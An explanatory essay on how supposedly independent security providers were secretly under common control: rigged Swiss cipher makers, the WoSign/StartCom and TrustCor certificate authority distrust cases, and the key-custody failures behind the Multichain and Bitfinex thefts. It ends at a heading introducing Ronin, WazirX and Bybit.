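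According to Crypto Museum's *Omnisec*, the Swiss parliamentary delegation GPDel reported in November 2020 that a second Swiss company, which it did not name, had also sold rigged equipment. Two weeks later *Rundschau*, a programme of the Swiss broadcaster SRF, identified the company as Omnisec and reported that the CIA and NSA had controlled it for many years. *Rundschau* also reported that Omnisec had sold manipulated devices to foreign governments and armies, and apparently even to Swiss customers. Omnisec had claimed that foreign intelligence never influenced it and that it was small enough to operate "under the radar". The company had filed for liquidation in February 2018.

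The accounts disagree on when the CIA took control of Omnisec, and the date matters. Crypto Museum's history of the Crypto AG operation implies that the CIA already owned Omnisec when Omnisec acquired Gretag's business. The museum's page on Omnisec names a Swiss businessman, Urs Ingold, as the first owner, while its page on Gretag names a Geneva holding company. The Omnisec page also says that the CIA bought two other European cipher companies after the BND left in 1994. If Omnisec was one of them, Gretag's former customers had at least seven more years with an independent supplier.

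Accounts also conflict about who acquired Gretag's business in encrypting banks' traffic on SWIFT, the international payment-messaging network. In one account, Gretag sold it to Omnisec just before AT&T, the American telephone company, bought the rest of Gretag in 1991. That account is probably wrong. The 1987 transfer excluded Gretag's civilian machines, including the Gretacoder 715. Crypto Museum's *Gretacoder 720* describes the 715's successor as a SWIFT encryptor, developed in the late 1990s by the company that Gretag had become. The SWIFT business therefore seems to have gone to AT&T.

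AT&T had also bought Datotek in 1989, so from 1991 a customer that used both Datotek and Gretag had two suppliers with the same owner. John Nugent, who had run Datotek, sat on the board of AT&T's Gretag subsidiary until 1993. Crypto Museum states that the CIA prompted the Gretag purchase and gained control of the ciphers as a result, but the same page elsewhere treats the CIA's role as a reasonable assumption. The common ownership is much better established than the CIA's involvement.

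### Encrypting every message twice

Chile and Egypt considered replacing their first supplier with a second, and Argentina used different systems side by side. In each case, a message still depended on a single cipher. A customer could instead have encrypted every message twice, using machines from two companies and separate keys. An eavesdropper would then have had to defeat both ciphers to read a message.

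Adding a second supplier's machine works only if the two machines really are different. The four-cell shift register from the Crypto AG example, with the key 1001, turned the message 01101001 into 11110011. If a second company's machine contains the same register with the key 0101, its output is 01011110, and adding this bit by bit to 11110011 gives 10101101.

The eavesdropper again guesses that the message begins with 0110. Adding that to the first four encrypted bits, 1010, gives 1100. This is neither machine's key, but a register of the same design that starts at 1100 produces 11000100, the sum of the two machines' outputs. The eavesdropper can use it to read the whole message, so the second encryption adds no protection. If the second machine's output were unpredictable, 1100 would only be the sum of two unknown numbers, and every possible key for the first machine would still fit.

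Practical ciphers combined their registers in more complicated ways, so they would not collapse so neatly. Machines from Crypto AG, Datotek, Siemens, TST and Gretag all used shift registers of this general type. Sharing a register type does not make two ciphers alike, but intelligence services also supplied or influenced several of the designs. A customer who combined Crypto AG and TST machines might have been using two ciphers from the same German experts, who would have known how both worked.

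### One-time tapes and domestic designs

A one-time tape removes the need to trust whoever designed the cipher. The sender adds a different random number to each character of the message, and the receiver uses an identical tape to subtract the same numbers. Both then destroy their tapes. The encrypted message and the tape are in effect two shares of a secret. By 1969 Argentina was the only country in the programme's Latin American market still using a machine that codebreakers could not attack, and Crypto Museum thinks the machine may have been a one-time tape model.

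The customer must still obtain random tapes, transport them securely and never reuse them. Reichert sold a generator that punched two copies at once. Some countries did not trust a foreign source of random numbers, so he sold them a version that only copied tapes, which they used with their own generators. This was sensible because the foreign supplier provided only the mechanical parts and the customer kept control of the secret. Later Mils machines counted the holes in each channel to check that there were about as many ones as zeros. This check can catch a faulty generator, but a predictable sequence can still pass it.

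Türkiye's case shows how a customer could lose this protection. Until the mid-1980s it encrypted diplomatic messages with a French one-time tape machine, but used it incorrectly, and both Western and Eastern services read the traffic. Türkiye knew the system was vulnerable, so it planned to order more Aroflex machines than it needed and use the surplus for its diplomats. Philips made these machines for NATO. Türkiye rejected Siemens's civilian version, probably because it expected the cipher to be weak.

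The NSA then worked with Philips and Dutch intelligence to build a special model for Türkiye. It looked like a genuine Aroflex but was a modified version of the machine Türkiye had rejected, and the NSA could read its messages. Siemens, also on the list of controlled companies, had declined to produce a special version because, according to Crypto Museum, Philips had designed the cipher and Siemens could not change it.

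A country can avoid foreign suppliers by designing its own machines. Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production, and Crypto AG's Iraqi market largely disappeared. But a country that builds its own machines needs people who can recognise a weak cipher, and for years they were hard to find. In *Book Review*, about a memoir by Datotek's co-founder Fred Kinch, Schneier (2025) recalls that the NSA hired anyone promising in the field and routinely blocked academic publication by classifying the work. By the late 1980s the NSA expected growing public knowledge to make it harder to design weak ciphers that could survive academic scrutiny.

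Hiring outside experts was cheaper than building a machine, but customers then had to trust the experts too. When Swiss police investigated Crypto AG, Swiss military officials told the CIA that they could ensure the investigation found no manipulation. They claimed that if the work went to ETH, the technical university in Zurich, they could handle four of the five mathematicians who might take part. The officials may have exaggerated their influence, and their claim does not prove that any of the mathematicians had agreed. Ueli Maurer, an ETH professor who advised Omnisec from 1988 to 2015, says that the NSA approached him in 1989 and that he turned it down, though he had previously denied being approached.

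Smaller countries still have to choose between buying encryption devices and building their own. FFG, Austria's research funding agency, lists a project on whether the country has the skills to make its own devices using internationally established ciphers. According to the project description, Austria lacks domestically made equipment and so protects its classified information with devices that foreign intelligence services may have influenced.

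## Who really controlled the certificate authorities WoSign, StartCom and TrustCor?

Crypto AG's customers had little chance of finding out who owned their supplier. Internet users rarely know who owns a certificate authority either, but browser makers check for them and discuss any suspicions on public mailing lists. In 2016 and 2022, these discussions exposed ties that certificate authorities had hidden or denied.

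Each browser relies on a root store, a list of root certificates belonging to authorities that the browser's maker trusts. An authority uses the private key behind its root certificate to sign intermediate certificates, and uses those to sign certificates for websites. The browser accepts a website's certificate if it can trace the signatures back to a root on its list. To stay on the list, an authority must pass regular audits and follow the standards of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of authorities and browser makers.

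A certificate authority's keys stay with the company when it is sold, so a buyer can acquire the power to vouch for any website without applying for it. For this reason Mozilla, which makes Firefox, required authorities to report any change in who controlled their certificates or operations. Markham (2016) wrote in *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* that the purpose was to maintain public trust through transparency. The version of Mozilla's policy that took effect in March 2025 keeps this requirement. If the buyer is new to Mozilla's programme, the policy also requires a public discussion, and the certificates can stay in the root store only if Mozilla approves the buyer.

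### The purchase of StartCom

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, bought its Israeli competitor StartCom through two new companies, both called StartCom CA Ltd. One opened in Hong Kong on 5 August 2015 and the other in Britain on 21 August. Around 1 November, the British company bought all the shares of the original StartCom from 15 shareholders. WoSign owned the Hong Kong company, which owned the British one. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, became a director of all three StartCom companies and the only director of the ones in Israel and Hong Kong.

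Gervase Markham, who led Mozilla's investigation, traced StartCom's ownership through public registers, though Israel and Hong Kong charged a fee for access. The British register alone would have been confusing, because it listed StartCom CA Ltd as the owner of StartCom CA Ltd. Markham needed the Hong Kong documents to find WoSign at the top of the ownership chain.

The companies had already denied the sale. In February 2016 Wang told Mozilla that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed, and the next day he described the British company as "one of the" shareholders, although it held every share. Eddy Nigg, StartCom's longtime representative, called WoSign a business partner. When a former employee tried to draw attention to the purchase, StartCom threatened legal action. After Markham published the ownership chain on 9 September, Wang replied that the transaction was not finished. A Hebrew-speaking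 lawyer checked the Israeli records at Mozilla's request and confirmed that the transaction had been completed on 1 November 2015.

StartCom's apparent independence was valuable to WoSign, although a second authority had never made browser users safer. The CA/Browser Forum allowed companies under common control only one vote between them, but WoSign and StartCom both voted on seven ballots after the purchase. They were also the two sponsors that one of those proposals needed. Neither company's vote decided a result.

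StartCom had also signed two of WoSign's root certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*. A browser that removed WoSign from its list but kept StartCom could therefore still have accepted many of WoSign's certificates.

### Matching patterns in the certificates

WoSign claimed that StartCom's systems were still separate. Mozilla's report *WoSign and StartCom*, which Markham announced on 26 September 2016, found evidence against this in the certificates.

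Each certificate has a serial number. WoSign's had 32 hexadecimal digits, and in recent certificates the first digit was always between 1 and 6. WoSign sent Mozilla the code that supposedly generated these numbers, but that code would have made all 15 hexadecimal digits other than 0 equally likely to come first. Each number would have had a 6 in 15 chance of starting with a digit from 1 to 6, so ten such numbers in a row would have occurred only about once in 10,000 attempts. The pattern was too regular to be chance, but Mozilla never found its cause.

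StartCom closed its website for an upgrade on 18 December 2015, and its certificates began to show the same pattern. It had issued fewer certificates on Fridays and Saturdays, the Israeli weekend, but now issued fewer on Saturdays and Sundays. During the closure it also issued three certificates in WoSign's name for Wang's personal blog. This type of certificate requires checks on the company it names, so Mozilla thought Wang had probably been in StartCom's offices that day.

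The serial numbers show that both companies used the same software, but not that they had the same owner. One supplier could have sold the system to two unrelated authorities, and Mozilla could not tell whether StartCom was using WoSign's servers or a copy of them. The evidence of common control was convincing because the ownership records also indicated it and StartCom switched systems only about six weeks after the purchase.

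### Certificates with false dates

Mozilla also caught WoSign backdating certificates to evade a ban on SHA-1. Authorities sign a short summary of each certificate, and SHA-1, an older method of producing that summary, had become insecure. The CA/Browser Forum prohibited new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, but the authority chooses that date, so it could create a certificate in 2016 and date it to December 2015.

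Mozilla found 62 suspicious WoSign certificates dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday. Almost all of WoSign's other certificates of this type were dated within Chinese working hours, with a visible gap for lunch, which suggests that staff issued them by hand. The 62 were spread over all 24 hours. Six of them also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a public logging system, which showed that WoSign had created them 10 to 28 days after their stated date. For WoSign's other certificates of this type with such timestamps, the gap was at most 51 hours.

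The timestamps proved that all six certificates had false dates, but only three proved a breach of the ban, because the other three timestamps were from 31 December. For the remaining certificates, Mozilla relied on the unlikely working pattern and on similar certificates that WoSign had issued for the same websites in 2016.

WoSign (2016) admitted in its report of 16 September that it had wrongly issued eight SHA-1 certificates, and blamed software errors. Two of the eight had gone to a researcher who changed one setting in StartCom's automated service and received WoSign certificates dated 20 December 2015. WoSign said the two companies used the same script. It maintained that another 47 suspicious certificates came from normal orders.

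The most revealing case involved Tyro, an Australian payment processor that had been buying certificates from GeoTrust, another authority. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate expired on 7 June 2016, and a new SHA-1 certificate appeared in the public logs the next day. StartCom had issued it with the date 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed. Tyro would have had to ask the browser makers publicly for an exception to get a SHA-1 certificate legitimately. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had used WoSign's backdating system to spare Tyro this process.

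WoSign confirmed most of this in October. Markham reported in *WoSign* (2016) that the company now admitted to backdating 64 certificates, some intentionally and others because of bugs, and that Wang had approved the ones for Tyro. Wang was running WoSign at the time, so his approval shows that WoSign's management could direct what StartCom signed.

### Qihoo 360 and the browsers' response

WoSign was itself a subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Qihoo 360. Tan (2016), Qihoo's chief security officer, explained that US securities law had required the company to disclose only "significant" subsidiaries, roughly those with more than 10% of the group's assets or income. WoSign was too small to qualify. Even a small authority can issue certificates for any website, so this rule for protecting investors did little to help browser makers. In the same discussion, Wang said he did not care who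 his shareholders' own shareholders were. Another participant noted that Mozilla did not require authorities to report a common parent, although the CA/Browser Forum did.

Qihoo offered to own WoSign and StartCom directly, remove Wang as WoSign's chief executive and give StartCom new management. It then asked the browser makers to judge the two companies separately. Ryan Sleevi, who had worked on Mozilla's report, objected that this would set a dangerous precedent, because a company could divide its business among subsidiaries that shared all their systems, and if one broke the rules the others would escape punishment. Markham was more willing to consider separate treatment, but only if StartCom quickly stopped sharing anything with WoSign.

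Qihoo's plan could have separated the two companies' staff and software, but both companies would still have had the same ultimate owner. In *about WoSign vote* (January 2017), Wang accepted that only one of the three companies should vote in the CA/Browser Forum and announced that it would be Qihoo.

The browser makers penalised WoSign and StartCom together. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced on 24 October that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October, citing the companies' deception. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor, which had missed several problems. Chrome adopted the same cut-off date. Whalley's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) reports that Apple had reached a similar view.

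Rejecting only new certificates kept websites with existing ones working. But browsers would again rely on dates chosen by companies that had falsified them, so Mozilla warned that it would immediately distrust all their certificates if it found more backdating. StartCom could reapply to Mozilla if it showed that WoSign had no control over its people or code.

Mozilla was asking questions about the purchase within four months and published the ownership chain after ten. The backdating came to light partly by luck. Whalley dates the start of the wider investigation to 17 August 2016, when GitHub, which hosts software projects, complained that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. That certificate resulted from a separate flaw, which let applicants add other people's domains to an order.

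### TrustCor's officers and investors

In the debate over WoSign, Sleevi observed that Mozilla had generally refused to count links to wiretapping businesses against an authority. Six years later, the main argument against TrustCor, a small authority registered in Panama, was its outside connections.

Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, came across TrustCor while investigating code that collected data from Android phones. According to the University of Calgary (2022), the Panamanian company Measurement Systems paid app makers to include this code, and Google banned the apps that contained it. Reardon (2022), in *concerns about Trustcor*, reported that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had been registered a month apart with the same officers. Reardon understood that these officers were involved in only three companies, whereas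 professional agents sometimes act as officers for hundreds of unrelated ones.

Egelman found that a test version of TrustCor's email app, MsgSafe, contained the data-collecting code in readable form. Every other copy he had seen was heavily disguised, which suggested that somebody working on MsgSafe had unusual access to the code. TrustCor replied that its developers had tried several outside tools and that it had never released the app beyond testing. It later acknowledged that a developer it had hired could see the source code.

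The evidence for a link to Packet Forensics, an Arizona company that sells interception equipment, was less direct. Vostrom Holdings, which did business as Packet Forensics, had registered internet addresses for both Measurement Systems and TrustCor. A Raymond Saulino had registered Measurement Systems in Virginia, and a man with almost the same name and the same home address was an officer of a Packet Forensics company. *An Untrustworthy TLS Certificate in Browsers* (Schneier, 2022) quotes a Washington Post report that Packet Forensics had sold interception services to US agencies for more than a decade. *Delegating trust is really, really, really hard (infosec edition)* (Pluralistic, 2022) had to correct a claim that TrustCor shared officers with Packet Forensics, when the overlap was with Measurement Systems.

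Rachel McPherson, who ran TrustCor's certificate operations, replied for the company. On 8 November 2022, in *False Claims and Media* (McPherson, 2022), she called its certificate programme "exemplary" and fully audited. The same day, she told Reardon that TrustCor had no officers in common with the other companies and suggested that someone might have created companies with similar names to harm TrustCor. But she admitted that the public records did not match her files.

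Ten days later she gave a different account. She said that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared a group of investment funds until mid-2021, but that TrustCor's employees now owned the company, although the paperwork was unfinished. She also said that an "exclusion agreement" had always kept investors away from the certificate business, and she continued to deny any relationship with Packet Forensics. Even if such an agreement existed, outsiders could not easily check whether the investors had followed it.

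Google and Apple raised further questions in the thread Reardon had started. TrustCor's auditor audited no other publicly trusted authority. The audit reports placed TrustCor's operations in Toronto, but TrustCor's own policy document put the data centres in Phoenix, Arizona. Ontario's business records showed that the company had ceased activity there at the end of 2016. TrustCor's certificates went mostly to customers of a single provider of internet addresses. None of this amounted to misuse, and Google found no wrongly issued website certificates when it examined TrustCor's record.

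### Two standards of proof

Mozilla nevertheless decided to reject TrustCor certificates dated after 30 November 2022 and to remove its roots once the existing website certificates had expired. The Benton Institute's *Web browsers drop TrustCor Systems, a mysterious company with ties to US military contractor* reported that Microsoft's Edge would also reject new certificates. Mozilla based its decision on facts that TrustCor had not disputed, including the shared officers and the data-collecting code in MsgSafe, but not on the alleged link to Packet Forensics.

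| | WoSign and StartCom | TrustCor |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | Company registers showed 100% ownership | TrustCor admitted past investors in common, but the current owners remained unclear |
| Misuse of certificates | Timestamps proved false dates, and WoSign later admitted backdating | Nobody found any |
| Reason for the penalty | Broken rules and deception | Risk to users outweighed the benefit |

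Browser makers had good reasons to accept weaker proof against TrustCor. Reardon could check website certificates in public logs, but knew of no comparable logs for the certificates TrustCor issued for email and software. An authority cooperating with a surveillance company might also need to misuse its powers only a few times, against chosen targets. Waiting for proof would have left users exposed, and removing a small authority caused most of them little trouble.

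The lower standard can also be unfair. TrustCor may have lost its business because of former investors it no longer answered to. In 2016 Sleevi had warned that judging authorities by their management and associates would make decisions more subjective and tend to favour established companies. However, TrustCor's changing answers gave Mozilla a reason to doubt its other assurances.

### How outsiders can detect a common owner

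Company registers are the best evidence of legal ownership, if every country in the chain keeps one and lets outsiders read it. They exposed WoSign quickly but would have been far less useful against Crypto AG, whose bearer shares could change hands without any public record. Registers can also be out of date, as TrustCor claimed its entries were. Since 2016 Britain has required companies to identify the people who ultimately control them, however many companies lie in between.

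Technical evidence can connect companies whose registration records show no link. In *Hidden Links*, Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025) studied Android apps for virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's internet traffic through the provider's servers. They compared the providers' business filings and examined popular apps for shared code, servers and keys. They identified three families of providers that presented themselves as separate companies. Together, the families had 18 apps and more than 700 million downloads from Google Play.

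Some of these apps contained the same built-in passwords for encrypting traffic. Anyone who extracted such a password could decrypt traffic they intercepted from other users of these apps, so switching to another brand in the same family would not have helped. Shared passwords are also stronger evidence of a link between brands than shared code. Competitors can buy the same code, but a password that works on another brand's servers suggests that one party runs the servers for both.

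Brands that share an operator may still have different owners, because one contractor could supply servers and software to several of them. The researchers could not establish from the apps who ultimately controlled each family, or show that anyone had used the weaknesses to read users' traffic. The download total also does not equal the number of people affected, since one person may install several apps or delete them.

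Questionnaires depend on the company's honesty, and WoSign gave false answers. The questionnaires were still useful because Mozilla could compare the answers with the registers and punish the deception, which was easier to prove than any plan to misuse StartCom. Mozilla's detailed questions also led TrustCor to disclose the investors it had shared with Measurement Systems, whom it had not mentioned in its first replies.

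## Were the key holders at Multichain and Bitfinex ever separate?

Public registers showed that WoSign had bought StartCom, but no register records who can log in to a company's servers or raise its payment limits. That kind of control was decisive in the losses at two cryptocurrency businesses, both of which had told customers that no single party could take their money. Bitfinex, an exchange in Hong Kong, lost nearly 120,000 bitcoin in August 2016. Multichain, a service for moving assets between blockchains, lost more than $127 million in July 2023.

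### Two ways to require several signatures

A blockchain accepts a payment only if it carries a valid digital signature, which the owner makes with a private key. Threshold signing divides that key among custodians, who sign together without rebuilding it. As a simplified example, take the key 7, split as before into the shares 12 and 21, modulo 26. Suppose a payment is represented by the number 3, and signing it means multiplying that number by the key. One custodian calculates 12 × 3 = 36, or 10 modulo 26. The other calculates 21 × 3 = 63, or 11. The results add up to 21, the same signature the whole key would produce (7 × 3), and neither custodian has seen the other's share. Real schemes are much more complicated, partly because anyone who saw this signature could work out the key from it.

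A multisignature wallet has several complete keys. A two-of-three wallet with keys A, B and C accepts signatures from any two of them, so a company that holds both A and B can spend the money without the holder of C.

Neither method shows outsiders whether the signers are separate. A threshold signature normally looks like one made with a single key, so the blockchain does not show how many custodians took part. A multisignature payment shows that two keys were used, but not who controlled them.

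### Multichain's network of signers

Multichain was a bridge between blockchains. When a user sent it a coin, it kept the coin and issued a substitute token on another blockchain. The Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) compares the token to an IOU, because its value depends on the bridge still having the original coin. Anyone who controlled the bridge's keys could take the coins that backed all the tokens.

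According to CoinMarketCap, a cryptocurrency data site, Multichain described its signers as a network of nodes that worked independently. It said each node produced part of the key, none could sign alone, and they never put the whole key together. The Fantom Foundation, a customer that later sued, says the user agreement also promised nodes "incapable of one-person control".

On 14 July 2023 the Multichain team gave a very different account, which the exchange Binance published on its website. The team said that all the node servers ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, Zhaojun, and that nobody else on the team could log in to it. After Chinese police detained him, the team asked the node operators about their servers and learned that someone had revoked the operators' access.

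| Date in 2023 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Police detain Zhaojun and take his computers, phones and hardware wallets | The team, partly citing his family |
| 24 May | Users find that their transfers are stuck | Users themselves |
| 4 June | Zhaojun's family logs in to the cloud platform with information from his home computer | The team |
| 7 July | More than $127 million leaves the bridge | Public blockchain records |
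| 7 July | Someone logs in to the cloud platform from an address in Kunming, China, and moves funds | Zhaojun's sister, as reported by the team |
| 9 July | The sister moves the remaining assets to two addresses that she controls | Blockchain records show transfers, but only the team identifies her |
| 13 July | Police detain the sister | The family, as reported by the team |

The operators may have been different people doing real work, but whoever controlled Zhaojun's account could lock them all out. The holder of a cloud account can usually copy a server's disk or reset its passwords, which exposes any key share stored there without special protection. The team did not explain exactly how anyone used the account to sign the transfers.

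A hypothetical example shows how much protection a shared account can remove. Suppose a bridge needs signatures from three of its five nodes, and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each node, independently of the others. The chance of breaking into at least three is about 0.9%. If one login opens all five nodes and the attacker has a 10% chance of stealing it, the chance of success is 10%, almost twelve times as high, even though the signing method is the same.

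If Multichain's nodes had been independent, the bridge should have lost no more than one key share when Zhaojun was detained. Instead, the team could not complete a server upgrade, according to DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested*. On 30 May the team announced that it could not reach Zhaojun, but it did not tell users about the cloud account until after the money was gone. It said it had followed legal advice not to disclose details of the police case.

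### Who moved Multichain's money

The team had a reason to put all the responsibility on a man who could not reply. But when it admitted that one account controlled the servers, it contradicted the company's advertising and invited lawsuits. That makes the admission more credible than the team's second-hand account of the July transfers.

By early July, the police had Zhaojun's devices and his family had used his login. An outsider could also have stolen the login. *DL News* noted that the team did not say whether the police or someone else had moved the money. Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that the team had blamed Zhaojun and his sister for the withdrawals, but in its own text the team blamed nobody for the transfers of 7 July. It named the sister only for those of 9 July, which it described as an attempt to protect the remaining assets. Blockworks also reported that Chainalysis, a company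 that traces cryptocurrency, suspected an inside job. The use of a valid login would support that suspicion but would not identify the person who used it.

Sources disagree even on how much the sister transferred. *DL News* and The Block put it at $220 million, while Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* gives about $107 million. The team's statement gives no total.

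The Singapore judgment for Fantom makes Multichain liable, but it is not independent evidence of who controlled the keys. Multichain never took part in the case, so Fantom won by default in January 2024. In July 2024 the judge awarded Fantom about $2.19 million, of which only $58,620.55 was for assets it lost in the July 2023 transfers. The rest was for coins it had lent to the bridge in April 2023. Fantom argued that the theft was possible because Multichain's chief executive had ultimate control of the assets, and it cited the Multichain team's public statement as an admission. The judge wrote that the facts came mainly from Fantom and that he was making no finding on whether its allegations were true.

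The Fantom Foundation said its real purpose was to have Multichain wound up so that a liquidator could take over. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025) reports that the company entered liquidation in Singapore in 2025. The liquidators are trying to recover about $63 million of the stolen money, held in USDC, a token tied to the dollar. Circle, which issues USDC, had frozen the three addresses holding the money to comply with a US seizure warrant, but the Justice Department later said it would lift the warrant because it could not identify the hackers. On 30 October 2025 a New York bankruptcy court ordered Circle to keep the addresses frozen. A group of investors has also claimed the money. The money is still there because Circle can block USDC at any address by itself. Multichain had said its own system did not have that degree of central control.

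### Who held Bitfinex's keys

Bitfinex adopted multisignature wallets after the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, criticised it for keeping customers' money in a wallet that only it controlled. Bitfinex hired BitGo, an American wallet company, as a cosigner. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Hong Kong Bitcoin Exchange BitFinex Loses Nearly 120,000 Bitcoins in Hack*, each customer received a separate address with three keys, any two of which could approve a payment. BitGo held one key and Bitfinex held two, one of them offline.

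CoinDesk's *What the Bitfinex Hack Means for Bitcoin Multi-Sig Security* reports that Bitfinex held two keys to ordinary traders' wallets. For customers who lent or borrowed for margin trading, Bitfinex, BitGo and the customer each held one key. About a year before the theft, Bitfinex's chief financial officer, Giancarlo Devasini, had claimed that the BitGo wallets made it impossible for customers to lose bitcoin through a hack of Bitfinex or theft by it. This was false from the start for ordinary traders, because Bitfinex, or a thief with both of its keys, could make payments without BitGo. Margin customers had better protection on paper, but Bitfinex and BitGo could still pay out a customer's money without the customer's key, so the customer depended on BitGo to refuse improper requests.

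On 2 August 2016, a thief took 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, in a little over three hours. The thief made more than 2,000 transfers, about 11 a minute, averaging fewer than 60 bitcoin each. A person could not have reviewed requests that fast, so any useful check by BitGo would have needed to be automatic or to stop the whole series.

The separate addresses did little to protect individual customers after the theft, because Bitfinex spread the loss by cutting account balances by about 36%. Customers whose own bitcoin had not been stolen also lost money.

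### Why BitGo's signature did not stop the theft

The thief could have obtained two valid signatures by stealing both of Bitfinex's keys, by breaking into both companies, or by using one Bitfinex key and getting BitGo's system to add its signature automatically. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, writes that withdrawals normally needed one signature from each company and that the thief "found a way to bypass BitGo's approval process". It is unclear from this wording whether BitGo's system signed the requests or never received them.

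Automatic signing is the most likely explanation. One of Bitfinex's keys was supposed to be offline, where a remote intruder could not easily reach it. The thief also raised a daily limit on transactions before emptying the wallets. If that limit was part of BitGo's service, someone who already had both of Bitfinex's keys would have had little reason to raise it. Protos' *‘Giancarlo’ keys managed poorly says post-hack Bitfinex security report* describes it as BitGo's limit, but it may have been part of Bitfinex's own system, which would weaken this second argument.

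BitGo's chief executive, Mike Belshe, said two days after the theft that its software had "functioned correctly". This is compatible with automatic signing, since software designed to approve every request within a set limit functions correctly when it approves such a request from a thief with the right credentials.

Suppose a cosigner automatically approves an exchange's payments up to 1,000 bitcoin a day. A thief who steals the exchange's online key can take 1,000 bitcoin before the cosigner refuses. But if the exchange can raise the limit to 200,000 with credentials kept on the same computer as the key, the thief can raise it too. The cosigner still has its own key, servers and staff, but its signature depends on instructions from the party it is supposed to check.

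In that situation BitGo would not have been an effectively independent signer, even though it was a separate company and nobody has shown that the thief broke into it. *CoinDesk* reported that BitGo may not have detected the unusual activity, and disclosed that its own parent company had a stake in BitGo. Belshe said that Bitfinex's arrangement was unique and that BitGo's other customers did not need to change theirs immediately.

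### What the Ledger Labs document describes

Bitfinex's owner, iFinex, commissioned an investigation from Ledger Labs, a Canadian consultancy, but never published the results. *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023), by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes a version of the report that its reporters obtained. OCCRP could not independently confirm the findings.

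According to the document, an administrator needed two of three "security keys" for any significant operation, including moving bitcoin, and Bitfinex kept two of them on one device. The hacker took two "security tokens", one linked to a generic "admin" email address and the other to Devasini's, and used them to raise the daily limit in less than a minute. The document did not blame Devasini for the hack, and he did not respond to OCCRP's questions.

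The tokens were almost certainly administrative credentials, used to log in and change settings, because a bitcoin wallet key is a secret number with no email address. It is less clear what the "security keys" were. Their two-of-three rule matches the wallets, and *Protos* assumes that they were wallet keys. But OCCRP says an administrator had to satisfy the rule to carry out operations on the exchange, which could mean a separate login system.

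If the two keys on the device were wallet keys, the device held everything needed to sign payments, and BitGo's key was irrelevant. If they were administrative credentials, the intruder could change the limits but still needed wallet signatures, and automatic approval by BitGo would explain the second signature. The raised limit supports the second reading. OCCRP adds that it is unclear whether the hacker broke into this device, so the document shows a dangerous practice but doesn't prove that it caused the loss.

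The document also criticises Bitfinex for not adopting controls that BitGo had proposed. Bitfinex did not restrict withdrawals to a list of approved addresses, and it kept its server logs only on the server itself. A copy on another machine might have survived when the intruder later deleted logs.

Bitfinex told OCCRP that the analysis was "incomplete" and "incorrect" and that negligence by "other counterparties" had led to the hack, but it did not dispute that the document was authentic. But in 2016, Bitfinex had joined BitGo in saying that BitGo was not at fault. BitGo declined to comment and did not specifically dispute the findings. *Protos* notes that Bitfinex had promised to explain the hack and never did, which makes its objections hard to assess.

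### What the Lichtenstein case adds

US agents arrested Ilya Lichtenstein in 2022, and he later admitted the hack. Prosecutors said he had spent months devising a way into Bitfinex's systems (Cryptonewz, 2024). According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he broke into the company's network, fraudulently authorised the transfers, and deleted credentials and logs that might have identified him. This account includes no break-in at BitGo.

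The record of Lichtenstein's guilty plea is less clear about how he obtained the second signature. *United States of America v. Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) quotes a customer's filing, which quotes prosecutors at the plea hearing as saying that he had gained access to "the keys necessary to authorize transactions". Taken literally, this could mean both of Bitfinex's wallet keys, but it could also mean one wallet key and the credentials that made BitGo's system sign. The court did not need to decide which, because he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and it was too late to charge him with the hack itself. The exact route therefore remains unproven, although he has confessed and served as a source for investigators.

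Ledger Labs had concluded from IP addresses that the attack probably came from Poland, but Lichtenstein was living in New York when agents arrested him. He may have been elsewhere in 2016, or he may have relayed his connection through Polish machines. The same caution applies to the login from Kunming at Multichain, because an IP address identifies a machine but not the person using it.

A court sentenced Lichtenstein to 60 months in prison in November 2024. He and his wife, Heather Morgan, had laundered 25,111 bitcoin, about a fifth of the amount stolen. Agents found the private keys to most of the rest in files in his online account. ABC News reported the authorities had recovered more than 96% of the stolen funds. In April 2025 the court awarded Bitfinex no restitution and left the ownership dispute between the company and some of its customers to a separate forfeiture proceeding.

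### Separate machines and separate decisions

According to Multichain's team, one person controlled every signer. Ten more nodes under the same cloud account would not have helped, because the same login would have given access to them too. The nodes needed different owners and administrators, with no shared account that could override them.

BitGo already had its own owners and staff, so the same remedy would have changed little at Bitfinex. If the automatic-signing explanation is right, BitGo needed a check that Bitfinex's credentials could not override. It could have set a limit that Bitfinex could not raise alone, or delayed any increase until a BitGo employee had phoned someone at Bitfinex. The delay would annoy an exchange whose customers expect fast withdrawals, but staff would only need to review the rare requests to raise a limit, and software could still approve ordinary payments.

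Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, an advocacy group that received donations from BitGo, proposed giving customers enough keys to spend their own money and leaving the service with only a backup. A thief would then have to break into each customer's device as well as the service. Customers would have a real veto, but they would have to protect their keys, and an exchange could no longer move their bitcoin without them.

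A review of the signing code could easily miss both weaknesses. After Multichain's collapse, the security researcher Mikko Ohtamaa told *DL News* that anyone could easily have discovered its dependence on one account or legal entity, and that audits should examine who is behind the keys. He was right about audits, but an outsider could not have seen the cloud account by looking at the blockchain. An auditor would have needed to ask who could reset each server and, at Bitfinex, who could change the limits. Even a careful signer can approve the wrong payment if the information on the screen is false, which played a part in the later thefts from WazirX and Bybit.

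## How were separate signers defeated at Ronin, WazirX and Bybit?

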